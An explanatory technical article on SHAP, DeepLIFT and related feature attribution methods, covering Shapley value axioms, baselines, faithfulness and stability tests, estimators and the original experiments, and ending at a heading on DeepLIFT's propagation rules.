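# SHAP, DeepLIFT and related feature attribution methods: what they explain, and how faithful and stable they are

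## What does a feature attribution say about a prediction?

A feature attribution divides one output of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs by assigning each input a number. There are dozens of methods for computing these numbers, and SHAP and DeepLIFT are two of the best known. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) lists healthcare, finance and climate modelling among the fields where people use them.

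*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives the example of a model that estimates a Titanic passenger's probability of survival from sex, age group and ticket class. The estimate is 32% when none of the three is known, and 67% for an adult woman in third class. The attribution assigns a large positive number to being female, a negative number to being in third class, and a slightly negative number to being an adult.

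Attribution methods treat a model as a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns a single number $f(x)$. A feature may be a column of a table, a pixel or a word. If the model sorts inputs into classes, $f(x)$ is the score for one class, such as the probability of survival. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) set the problem up this way in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Attribution scores for one prediction are called local. Global scores summarise many predictions, usually as the mean of the absolute local scores, which shows how large a feature's scores tend to be but not their direction.

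### Compared with what?

To divide an output among the input features, a method has to compare it with some starting point. In the Titanic example, the attributions account for the gap between 32% and 67%, and a different starting point would give a different gap. Some methods compare the input with a single chosen input, called the reference or baseline, such as a black image or a row of zeros. Others average over a set of comparison inputs, called the background data.

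The choice of comparison group can change the attributions considerably. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) examines a model that predicts whether a borrower will default, using the example of a high-income applicant who was rejected with a score of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, the applicant's income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants only, whose average was 0.05, the same three features got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both cases. Both sets of attributions are correct for their own comparison, but an applicant who asks "why was I rejected?" probably means the comparison with people who were accepted. Merrick and Taly give the similar example of a student with a B+, who learns more from a comparison with A− work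 than with the whole class's work.

Gradient methods don't use a reference. The gradient for feature $i$ is the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Gradient × input multiplies this derivative by the feature's value, giving $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. Researchers first proposed it to sharpen attribution heatmaps for images.

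Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between gradients and gradient × input with two investments. A linear model predicts total capital in ten years as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks about ten times as important. But if the saver has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, gradient × input gives 105,000 and 10,000, which ranks the first higher. The gradients are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, while the products show how much each investment contributes to the predicted 115,000 dollars. The products add up exactly to that total because the model is linear and the implied reference is zero dollars in both investments.

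Most models that need explaining are not linear. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes saturation, where the gradient of a well-fitted model may be close to zero. If a classifier's output has already reached 99.9%, small changes to any one pixel barely affect it, so the gradient and gradient × input can both be tiny even for the pixels that produced that output.

### The Shapley value

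Interactions between features can also mislead a method that removes features one at a time. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the example of 1 OR 1, which equals 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the result unchanged, so such a method would assign no importance to either.

The Shapley value avoids this by looking at features in every combination. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it for cooperative games, in which a set $N$ of $n$ players can form groups, and $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ earns on its own. Let the players arrive one by one and credit each with the change in earnings on arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all $n!$ possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, called it a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". As a formula:

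$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what player $i$ adds by joining group $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, because the members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders.

To apply this to a prediction, we treat the features as players and define the value function $v(S)$ as the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so someone has to choose how $v$ handles them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard this as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. The simplest option is to replace each missing value with the reference's value for that feature.

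Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, use a toy model of sickness. The sickness score is 5 if a patient has exactly one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 with neither. Take a patient with both, and a person with no symptoms as the reference. There are only two orders to average over:

| Order of arrival | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
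| --- | --- | --- |
| Fever, then cough | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Cough, then fever | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each symptom gets 1, and the two add up to the patient's score of 2. The same procedure fixes the OR example, where each value gets ½ against a reference of 0 OR 0. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead average over all four possible inputs, so they start from an expected result of ¾ and split the remaining ¼ equally, giving each value ⅛.

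The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to what all the players earn together, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N)$, where the empty group earns nothing. For a model, the scores add up to the output minus the comparison output, a property also called completeness.
- Symmetry: if $i$ and $j$ add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
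- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Linearity: the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values, $\phi(v+w) = \phi(v) + \phi(w)$.

Shapley himself used three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* sets out. His version of efficiency applies to any group that contains every player who makes a difference, so it already gives every other player a value of zero. All of these axioms are conditions on $v$, so what they imply about the model depends on how the analyst built $v$ from it.

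Computing the average exactly also becomes impractical as the number of features grows. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ groups, more than a billion when $n$ is 30, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the average from a random sample of orders.

Shapley published his value in 1953. It reached statistical models in 2001, when Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin applied it to linear regression. The book chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with applying it to single predictions. Meanwhile, neural network researchers developed their own approach. In 2015 Sebastian Bach and colleagues published layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which redistributes a network's output backwards, layer by layer, to the inputs. In 2016 Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues published the first version of DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from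 a reference, and a second version followed in 2017. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended Štrumbelj's method to cover several others. In 2017 SHAP brought LRP, DeepLIFT and the Shapley methods under one definition, with a theorem that singles out the Shapley value.

### Four readings of one score

Go back to the patient with both symptoms, whose fever has a score of +1. What may a reader conclude from that?

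This patient's sickness score is 2 points higher than that of a person with no symptoms, and averaging over the orders in which symptoms can be added assigns 1 of those points to fever. The attribution describes only how the difference between the two scores is divided among the symptoms. People tend to read three further things into it that the definition doesn't support.

A feature's attribution score does not measure sensitivity, which is how the model responds to changes near this input. Fever's score is +1, yet removing fever raises the output from 2 to 5. The score averages two effects of adding fever, +5 and −3, and only the −3 is the effect when the patient's other features are kept as they are. For smooth models, the gradient is the right measure of sensitivity, and the investment example shows that it can rank features in the opposite order from their attribution scores.

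A feature attribution also doesn't reliably show what to change to get a different output. A reader who wants to lower the sickness score might start by removing a symptom with a positive attribution, but in this example that raises the score. Only removing both symptoms brings it to 0. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue more generally that Shapley values are not a natural solution to the goals people have for explanations. It is better to test a change by running the model on the changed input. Even that can mislead because, as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out, a real change in one feature may cause a change in another. For example, a borrower who takes a better-paid job in another city changes location as well as income.

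A feature attribution does not necessarily identify causes in the world, though it is tempting to read it that way. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) describes a hypothetical model of lung cancer with genotype, smoking and chest pain as inputs, in which smoking has no further bearing on the model's output once the genotype is known. The value function still captures associations, so reading the Shapley values as causal influence can mislead. Chest pain is perhaps the clearer example, since it may well help to predict cancer, but treating it with painkillers does not cure the cancer. Attributions and causal effects can also differ in scope. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) works with causal graphs but still distinguishes the two, because an average causal effect describes a population, while a local attribution splits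 one individual's deviation from a baseline.

A feature attribution can correctly be read as causal in a narrow sense, as a description of how the program's inputs affect its output. *Causal Shapley Values* reports the argument that an algorithm's inputs are formally distinct from the features they record. For example, typing a different number into the income field causes the program to return a different output without changing anyone's actual income.

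A score of zero is no easier to interpret than a nonzero score. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant": the function ignores the feature, the feature is statistically unrelated to the outcome, leaving it out does not reduce accuracy, or intervening on it changes nothing. A feature can easily be irrelevant in one sense but not another. If a dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, a model may depend heavily on the Celsius column even though dropping it would not reduce accuracy.

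### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is the degree to which attribution scores reflect what the model computes. It is separate from whether the model is right and whether the explanation looks sensible. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations that match their expectations, which penalises a method that accurately reports a model's odd behaviour.

Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three existing tests and shows that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency keeps only the features that an explanation picks out and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Comprehensiveness deletes those features and checks whether the prediction falls. Infidelity perturbs the input in many ways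 and measures the squared difference between the change implied by the scores and the actual change. The OR example suggests why the tests can disagree. An explanation of 1 OR 1 that names only the first value passes sufficiency perfectly, since 1 OR 0 is 1, but fails comprehensiveness completely, since 0 OR 1 is also 1.

On the sickness score, infidelity depends on which symptoms are deleted. The attribution scores correctly predict a drop of 2 when both symptoms are deleted. When only fever is deleted, they predict a drop of 1, but the output rises by 3, giving a squared error of 16. No pair of scores would get every deletion right, because fever and cough would each need a score of −3 and the two would have to sum to 2. Part of the error therefore comes from representing an interaction with one number per feature. A claim that a method "is faithful" means little unless the reader knows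 which test was used.

Stability is the degree to which scores or rankings stay the same when something changes that should not affect them. A stable method is not necessarily faithful. For example, a method that gave every feature a score of 1 for every prediction would be perfectly stable. Raskutti and colleagues also note that a stable conclusion can address the wrong notion of relevance.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) reviews definitions of stability, most of which require similar inputs to get similar explanations. The paper's own measure reruns the method on the same input, because many methods use random sampling and can return different scores each time. Sengupta and colleagues also consider redundant features, retraining and shifts in the data. An analyst can also vary the background data, for instance by drawing a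 fresh sample from the same population.

Deciding which changes should not affect the scores takes some judgement. A small change to the input may push it across a threshold in the model, and then the scores should change. Swapping one random sample of loan applicants for another should make little difference, but swapping a sample of all applicants for one of accepted applicants changes what the scores measure. Retraining is harder to judge, because two training runs on the same data can produce models that are equally accurate but compute their predictions differently. Scores that are faithful to each model will then disagree. New datasets raise a similar difficulty. If a feature's rank changes between two hospitals, the attribution method may be at fault, or the patients may be different.

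## What does SHAP unify, and what does its uniqueness theorem prove?

SHAP began when Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing methods, which their inventors had justified in quite different ways, all return a small linear model that approximates the original model around a single prediction. The name is short for Shapley additive explanations, and "additive" refers to that linear model.

To define it, give each feature a switch $z'_i$ that is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. An additive feature attribution method explains a prediction with a function of the form

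$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i, \qquad z' \in \{0,1\}^M$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the value when every switch is off, and $\phi_i$ is the amount that feature $i$ adds when its switch is on. The $M$ features can be coarser than the model's raw inputs, for example patches of an image instead of pixels. Since the model cannot run on switches, each method also needs a mapping $h_x$ that turns a row of switches into a proper input. The row $x'$ that describes the actual input $x$ must map back to it ($h_x(x') = x$). The method's designer chooses what an "off" switch does.

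For the patient with fever and cough, the Shapley scores give $g(z') = z'_1 + z'_2$. This matches the model's sickness score for a person with neither symptom (0) and for the patient (2). For a person with only a fever, it gives 1, but the model's score is 5. So "additive" describes the explanation, and the model itself need not be additive.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, fits $g$ directly. It makes many altered copies of the input by turning switches off, runs the model on them, and fits a linear regression to the outputs, with more weight on copies close to the original. It can also add a penalty for complicated explanations. The other five methods get their scores by different routes:

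| Method | What replaces an absent feature | Where the scores come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | A word count of zero, or the average of neighbouring image patches | Weighted regression on altered copies |
| DeepLIFT | The reference value | A backward pass through the network |
| LRP | Zero | The same backward pass, with every neuron's reference activation fixed at zero |
| Shapley regression values | Nothing, because the analyst retrains the model without the feature | The Shapley formula over all the retrained models |
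| Shapley sampling values | Values from the training data | The Shapley formula over a sample of orders |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Values from the data | A nearly identical sampling scheme |

DeepLIFT, for instance, fits the definition with $\phi_0 = f(r)$, the output at the reference $r$, because its scores add up to $f(x) - f(r)$. All six methods share this form, but they replace absent features with different things, so two of them can give the same feature different scores without either containing a mistake.

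### The three properties and Theorem 1

Lundberg and Lee list three properties they consider desirable for the numbers in $g$. The model's output under a given row of switches $z'$ is $f_x(z') = f(h_x(z'))$, which is the value function in different notation. The same row with feature $i$ switched off is $z' \setminus i$.

- Local accuracy: $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i x'_i$. This is completeness, with $\phi_0$ as the output when every feature is absent.
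- Missingness: if $x'_i = 0$, then $\phi_i = 0$. A word that does not occur in a review gets no credit for the review's rating. For a table row with every column filled in, this property has no work to do.
- Consistency: let $\Delta_i(f, z') = f_x(z') - f_x(z' \setminus i)$ be what feature $i$ adds to a given row. If a second model $f'$ has $\Delta_i(f', z') \ge \Delta_i(f, z')$ for every row, then $\phi_i(f', x) \ge \phi_i(f, x)$. In other words, if a change to the model increases what a feature adds in every combination, or leaves it the same, the feature's score must not fall.

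Theorem 1 states that, for a given mapping $h_x$, only one additive explanation has all three properties, and that its scores are the Shapley values of $f_x$. The theorem relies on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, who showed that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a condition much like consistency.

Theorem 1 is false as printed. Young's result needs symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee left out because they believed that consistency implies it. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample: a rule that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it makes. On the sickness score, starting with fever, this gives 5 to fever and −3 to cough. Local accuracy holds because the changes add up to the total. Consistency holds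 because a feature whose effect grows in every combination also has a larger effect in the one combination that the rule uses. But symmetry fails, because the two symptoms get different credit even though the model treats them identically. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a comment written after discussions with the SHAP authors, proves more generally that any weighted average over orders satisfies local accuracy and consistency.

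The repair is simple. van Batenburg puts symmetry back, restricts it and consistency to the features that are present in $x$, and proves the corrected theorem. Nobody's SHAP scores change as a result. (The 2017 paper's formula for the scores also contained an indexing slip, which its authors have since corrected in an erratum.)

Still, the missing axiom, symmetry, is a real choice because it forces every order to count equally. The comment illustrates this with a made-up analyst who estimates the probability that a health worker has COVID-19. The estimate starts at 10% and rises to 98% once the analyst knows that the worker has a fever, a positive swab and no dry cough. Averaged over all six orders of learning these facts, the fever accounts for about 7 of those 88 percentage points. In practice, people check for fever and cough before they take a swab, and if we average only over the orders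 in which the swab comes last, the fever accounts for 10 points. Equal weights are a sensible default for debugging a model, but they are less obviously right for judging how useful a temperature check is in a clinic.

### Unique once someone has defined "absent"

The phrase "for a given mapping" matters more than the gap in the proof. Kumar and colleagues point out that a Shapley method must specify a value for every incomplete set of features, and that the theorem applies only once those values are specified.

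Take the same patient and the same sickness model, and change only what "absent" means. With a symptom-free person as the reference, fever and cough get +1 each. Now suppose instead that an absent symptom takes its average effect over a population in which all four combinations of fever and cough are equally common. The starting point becomes the population average, $(0 + 5 + 5 + 2)/4 = 3$. Knowing only that the patient has a fever gives $(5 + 2)/2 = 3.5$, and the same goes for cough. Knowing both gives 2. The Shapley value of fever is then

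$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(3.5 - 3) + (2 - 3.5)\right] = -0.5$$

and cough gets −0.5 as well. Fever raises the output in the first account and lowers it in the second, and each account is the unique solution for its own value function. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

This also limits what the theorem can prove about rival methods. Lundberg and Lee conclude that any additive feature attribution method whose scores are not Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. Once the symmetry axiom is restored, the method might violate symmetry instead. The conclusion holds if SHAP and the rival method treat absent features the same way; otherwise, the rival's scores might be the Shapley values of a different game.

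SHAP defines $f_x(z') = E[f(z) \mid z_S]$, the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$, where $S$ is the set of features switched on in $z'$. Lundberg and Lee simplify this in two optional steps. If the features are independent, one can average over the absent features without conditioning on the known ones. If the model is also linear, one can replace each absent feature by its mean. Conditional SHAP keeps the original definition, while marginal SHAP uses only the first step, and the two can differ substantially when features are correlated.

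### Computing the scores

In a university lecture on SHAP, Lee (2022), who co-wrote the 2017 paper, treats removing features and estimating the scores as separate challenges. This separation is useful because scores can be estimated very precisely from the wrong value function. The following discussion assumes that the value function has already been chosen.

Exact calculation quickly becomes infeasible because $M$ features have $2^M$ combinations. For one image explanation, van Batenburg estimates that a single exact score would take at least 300 years to compute, while an approximation for the whole image took about ten minutes. Evaluating fewer combinations can reduce the computation. *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation* (Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that skips all groups above a chosen size, then proposes evaluating only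 groups of features that are statistically linked. Both methods save time but introduce some error that more computing will not remove.

Permutation sampling, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko used, averages the changes in output over a random sample of orders and has no such built-in error. The average approaches the Shapley value as the number of orders grows, but it can do so slowly because, as *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values (2025)* explains, each sampled change informs only one feature's score, and the variance is large when those changes are large.

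**KernelSHAP** estimates all the scores together. Lundberg and Lee's second theorem shows that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one drops the penalty and gives each row of switches the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features switched on. For the empty and the full row the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, which amounts to requiring that $g$ match the model exactly at those two points. With four features, a row with one or three of them on has weight ¼, and a row with two on has weight ⅛. LIME favours copies close to the original input. The Shapley kernel gives nearly empty rows as much weight as nearly full ones, so it counts what a feature does alone as well as what it does in company.

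In practice KernelSHAP samples some rows, fills in the absent features from background data, runs the model, and solves the regression under the constraint that the scores add up correctly. On the sickness score there are only two rows to fit, fever alone and cough alone, with equal weights and an output of 5 each. The starting point is 0, so the task is to minimise

$$(5 - \phi_1)^2 + (5 - \phi_2)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_1 + \phi_2 = 2$$

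Substituting $\phi_2 = 2 - \phi_1$ gives $(5 - \phi_1)^2 + (3 + \phi_1)^2$, whose derivative $4\phi_1 - 4$ is zero at $\phi_1 = 1$. So both scores are 1, as before. The regression gives the exact Shapley values here, but it describes the model poorly, since even the best fit misses both outputs by 4.

The weights matter because local accuracy can fail without them. An ordinary regression on all four combinations, with equal weights and no constraint, also gives each symptom a score of 1, but its starting point is 2, so it predicts 4 for a patient whose sickness score is 2.

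The regression result is older than SHAP. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Abraham Charnes and colleagues, who published it in 1988. Lundberg and Lee mention in a footnote that they came across the parallel while preparing their paper. Their proof has a small gap because it treats the two infinite weights as a limit and assumes that the minimum behaves well as the weights grow. Van Batenburg proves the result differently, so the gap does not affect KernelSHAP.

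**Linear SHAP** needs no sampling at all. For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$ with independent features, the score is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

Go back to the saver whose capital in ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. Suppose that the average saver has 80,000 and 2,000. Then the first investment scores +21,000 and the second −10,000, on top of an average prediction of 104,000, and the total is again 115,000. Against a reference of zero dollars, the second investment scored +10,000. (Lundberg and Lee give the starting point as $b$, which is right only if the average features contribute nothing. In general it is $b + \sum_j w_j E[x_j]$.)

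### TreeSHAP

Many models for tabular data are sums of decision trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents a fast algorithm that computes exact SHAP values for these models. It is based on a rule for running a tree when only some features are known. At a split on a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that the input takes. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighting each by the share of training examples that went that way.

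Applying this rule separately to every set of features takes time of order $TLM2^M$ for $M$ features and $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each. TreeSHAP instead goes through each tree once and tracks the fraction of sets of each size that would reach the current branch. It tracks sizes separately because the Shapley formula weights sets by size. Only the features on the path to a leaf can matter there, so the work depends on the tree's depth $D$, and the time falls to order $TLD^2$. With 30 features and trees of depth 6, this replaces a factor $M2^M$ of about 32 billion with $D^2 = 36$. By linearity, a feature's score for a sum of trees is the sum of its scores for each tree.

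The saving in computing time let people use the scores in new ways. On a kidney disease dataset with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimate that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce low-variance scores. "Exact" here means free of sampling error. The scores still depend on the rule chosen for handling unknown features, and the same software offers another version that averages over background examples.

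An older heuristic for trees, due to Saabas, follows the input down the tree and credits each change in the expected output to the feature at that split. It therefore uses a single order of features, the one along the path. Suppose a tree returns 1 if A and B are both true, each is true half the time, and both are true for the input being explained. If the tree splits on A first, the expected output goes from ¼ to ½ to 1, so A gets ¼ and B gets ½. If it splits on B first, the function is the same but the scores are swapped. SHAP gives each feature ⅜ in both trees. Lundberg and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to not averaging over all orders, but the counterexample to Theorem 1 shows that a single order can be consistent if it stays fixed. Saabas scores are inconsistent because the order depends on how the tree is built.

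The paper also introduces SHAP interaction values, which split each score into a main effect and a share of each pairwise interaction. For the sickness score, the interaction between fever and cough is $2 - 5 - 5 + 0 = -8$. Each symptom gets half of it, so fever's score of +1 becomes a main effect of +5 and an interaction of −4. The main effect shows what a symptom does on its own, which the original scores hide. The drawback is that the output is a table of $M^2$ numbers instead of a list of $M$.

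### Faster estimators since 2025

Models without a convenient structure still need sampling, and several recent methods reduce the number of model runs. Leverage SHAP (Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter, 2025) changes how KernelSHAP samples groups of features for its regression. According to *RelShap (2026)*, it first picks a group size, with every size about equally likely, and then picks a random group of that size, so very small and very large groups no longer dominate. *PolySHAP (2026)* restates Leverage SHAP's accuracy guarantee, under which the number of groups needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The new sampling may not help every variant of KernelSHAP, though. For an unbiased version, *Adalina (2026)* derives upper bounds of the same order with and without it, $n \log n$ for $n$ features.

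Other methods replace the linear model with a more flexible one. PolySHAP adds products of features to the regression. Regression MSR trains a second model to approximate the value function, computes that model's Shapley values, and uses the sampled groups to correct for the approximation's errors.

Any value function splits into an odd part, $\frac{1}{2}[v(S) - v(S^c)]$, and an even part, $\frac{1}{2}[v(S) + v(S^c)]$, where $S^c$ contains the features not in $S$. The Shapley value depends only on the odd part, and OddSHAP, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, uses this fact. This fact also explains why estimators do better when they sample each group of features together with its complement, which people had done for years without a general theory. The pairing separates the two parts, so errors in fitting the even part no longer affect the scores.

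The odd part of the sickness score is −1 with no symptoms, 0 with either symptom alone, and 1 with both. The score of 5 for a single symptom drops out, so fever and cough would still get an attribution of 1 each if that score were 50 or 0.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators by computing scores for 30 predictions on each of eight problems where the exact values were known. The table gives the average squared error on three of the problems when each method could query the value function about 100 times per feature. The columns use different units, so errors can only be compared within a column.

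| Estimator | Film reviews (14 word pieces) | Health survey (79 features) | Crime data (101 features) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.0035 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.00062 | 0.75 |
| Regression MSR | 0.000031 | 0.00024 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000058 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank across the eight problems, but it needs a fairly large number of samples to outperform the other estimators. A competing estimator that assumes there are no interactions among five or more features beat it on most of the tree models where both ran, but did much worse on the two neural networks. Sampling error is now a smaller concern for a model with a hundred features than it was in 2017, but none of these estimators helps with choosing the value function.

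### What the 2017 experiments tested

Lundberg and Lee supported their theory with three kinds of experiment, the first of which tested efficiency. They explained one input to each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100, and tracked a single feature's score as the number of model runs increased. Over 200 repetitions at each sample size, KernelSHAP gave more accurate estimates from fewer runs than permutation sampling. LIME's scores could differ substantially from the SHAP values. This is good evidence that KernelSHAP's regression is an efficient estimator on those two trees, and the result has held up in later benchmarks of methods derived from it.

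The second kind tested agreement with people. On the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, 30 participants divided the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. Another 52 divided 5 dollars of winnings among three men in a story. The men had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and their joint prize was one dollar for each correct answer by the highest scorer.

The Shapley shares in the second study are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. The third man never raises the maximum, so he gets nothing and his place in the order makes no difference. If the first man arrives before the second, he adds 5 dollars and the second adds nothing. If the second man arrives first, he adds 4 and the first adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives the first man $(5 + 1)/2 = 3$ and the second $(0 + 4)/2 = 2$. Lundberg and Lee found that SHAP agreed with the most common human answer much more closely than LIME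 or DeepLIFT did.

How much this supports SHAP depends partly on which other rules would also have matched people's answers. In the sickness study, any rule that treats the two symptoms alike and adds up to 2 must give each symptom 1. The prize study is a sharper test because splitting the prize in proportion to correct answers would give about 2.78, 2.22 and 0, which differs from the Shapley split. Lundberg and colleagues ran a larger symptom study in 2019, in which 33 people explained 12 cases built from fever, cough and an irrelevant headache. The Shapley methods matched the consensus in all 12, while Saabas scores missed several. But fever and cough again had equal roles in every model, so splitting the credit equally between whichever of them was present would also have matched the consensus.

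Lundberg and Lee assume that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. For toy functions, such agreement is some evidence of faithfulness. The participants could grasp the whole function, so their answers did not rest on a wrong guess about how it worked, and a method that gives bizarre answers in such easy cases would be hard to justify.

But the studies asked people to assign credit, which is a question about fair division. A participant can know that curing only the fever would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5 and still split the credit equally. The agreement therefore suggests that many people share Shapley's idea of a fair split, at least for two or three players, but it is weak evidence about whether someone who sees only the scores would learn how the model behaves. Small functions can also provide evidence against SHAP. *SHAP scores fail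 pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds (2024)* reports that arbitrarily many Boolean classifiers have unsatisfactory SHAP scores, and finds the same problems in regression models whose output changes smoothly.

The third experiment came closer to testing faithfulness, since it measured changes in a trained network's output. Lundberg and Lee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and used each method to choose which pixels to erase to make an 8 more likely to be classified as a 3. They erased up to 20% of the pixels in 20 random images and measured how far the network's log odds moved from 8 towards 3. The log odds moved further when the scores used to choose the pixels were closer to the Shapley values. However, the experiment covered only one network, one pair of digits and 20 images. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because KernelSHAP and LIME explained the network's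 output while the two versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of the layer before it.

The 2019 paper reports a broader test of the same sort, which compares eight explanation methods on three types of model using 21 measures. TreeSHAP performs best overall on the kidney data and on two synthetic datasets. Three of the measures are speed, local accuracy and a guarantee of consistency, where TreeSHAP has an advantage by design. The other 18 keep or remove the highest-scoring features and record how the model's output or accuracy changes. These tests of faithfulness also need a way to represent absent features, so each comes in three versions, which replace them with average values, with values from random training examples, or with values estimated from the remaining features. The last version avoids impossible patients, such as one with anaemia and a normal haematocrit (the share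 of the blood's volume that red cells take up), but Lundberg and colleagues warn that it also rewards methods for giving credit to correlated features.

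## How does DeepLIFT pass credit back through a network?

TreeSHAP is fast because it works through the trees themselves instead of running the model on thousands of altered inputs. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) does much the same for neural networks, using two ordinary runs of the network and one backward pass, however many features there are. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) sets out its rules.

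A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and usually applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output is called its activation.

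To explain a prediction, the analyst picks a reference input and runs the network on both it and the actual input. Each neuron's difference-from-reference is $\Delta t = t - t^0$, where $t$ is its activation on the actual input and $t^0$ is its activation on the reference. DeepLIFT divides up these differences rather than the activations themselves.

### Multipliers and their chain rule

Suppose that neurons $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together determine $t$. DeepLIFT gives each of them a contribution $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$, the part of $\Delta t$ that it attributes to $\Delta x_i$, and requires that

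$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this summation-to-delta. For the input features and the network's final output, it is the same thing as completeness.

To carry credit through many layers, DeepLIFT turns each contribution into a multiplier, which is the contribution per unit of difference:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

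A multiplier resembles a partial derivative, except that it covers the whole distance from the reference to the actual input instead of a tiny change. Like derivatives, multipliers follow a chain rule. With inputs $x_i$, a hidden layer $y_j$ and an output $z$,

$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta z} = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}$$

No credit gets lost on the way. If each layer satisfies summation-to-delta, then so does the whole network:

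$$\sum_i \Delta x_i\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta z} = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z} \sum_i \Delta x_i\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j} = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}\, \Delta y_j = \Delta z$$

DeepLIFT needs only a rule for each type of layer, and it uses the chain rule to combine the results across layers. Deep learning software already computes gradients by passing derivatives backwards in this way, so the method is easy to build and quick to run. By comparison, hiding the pixels of a 784-pixel image one at a time takes 784 runs of the network.

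### The Linear and Rescale rules

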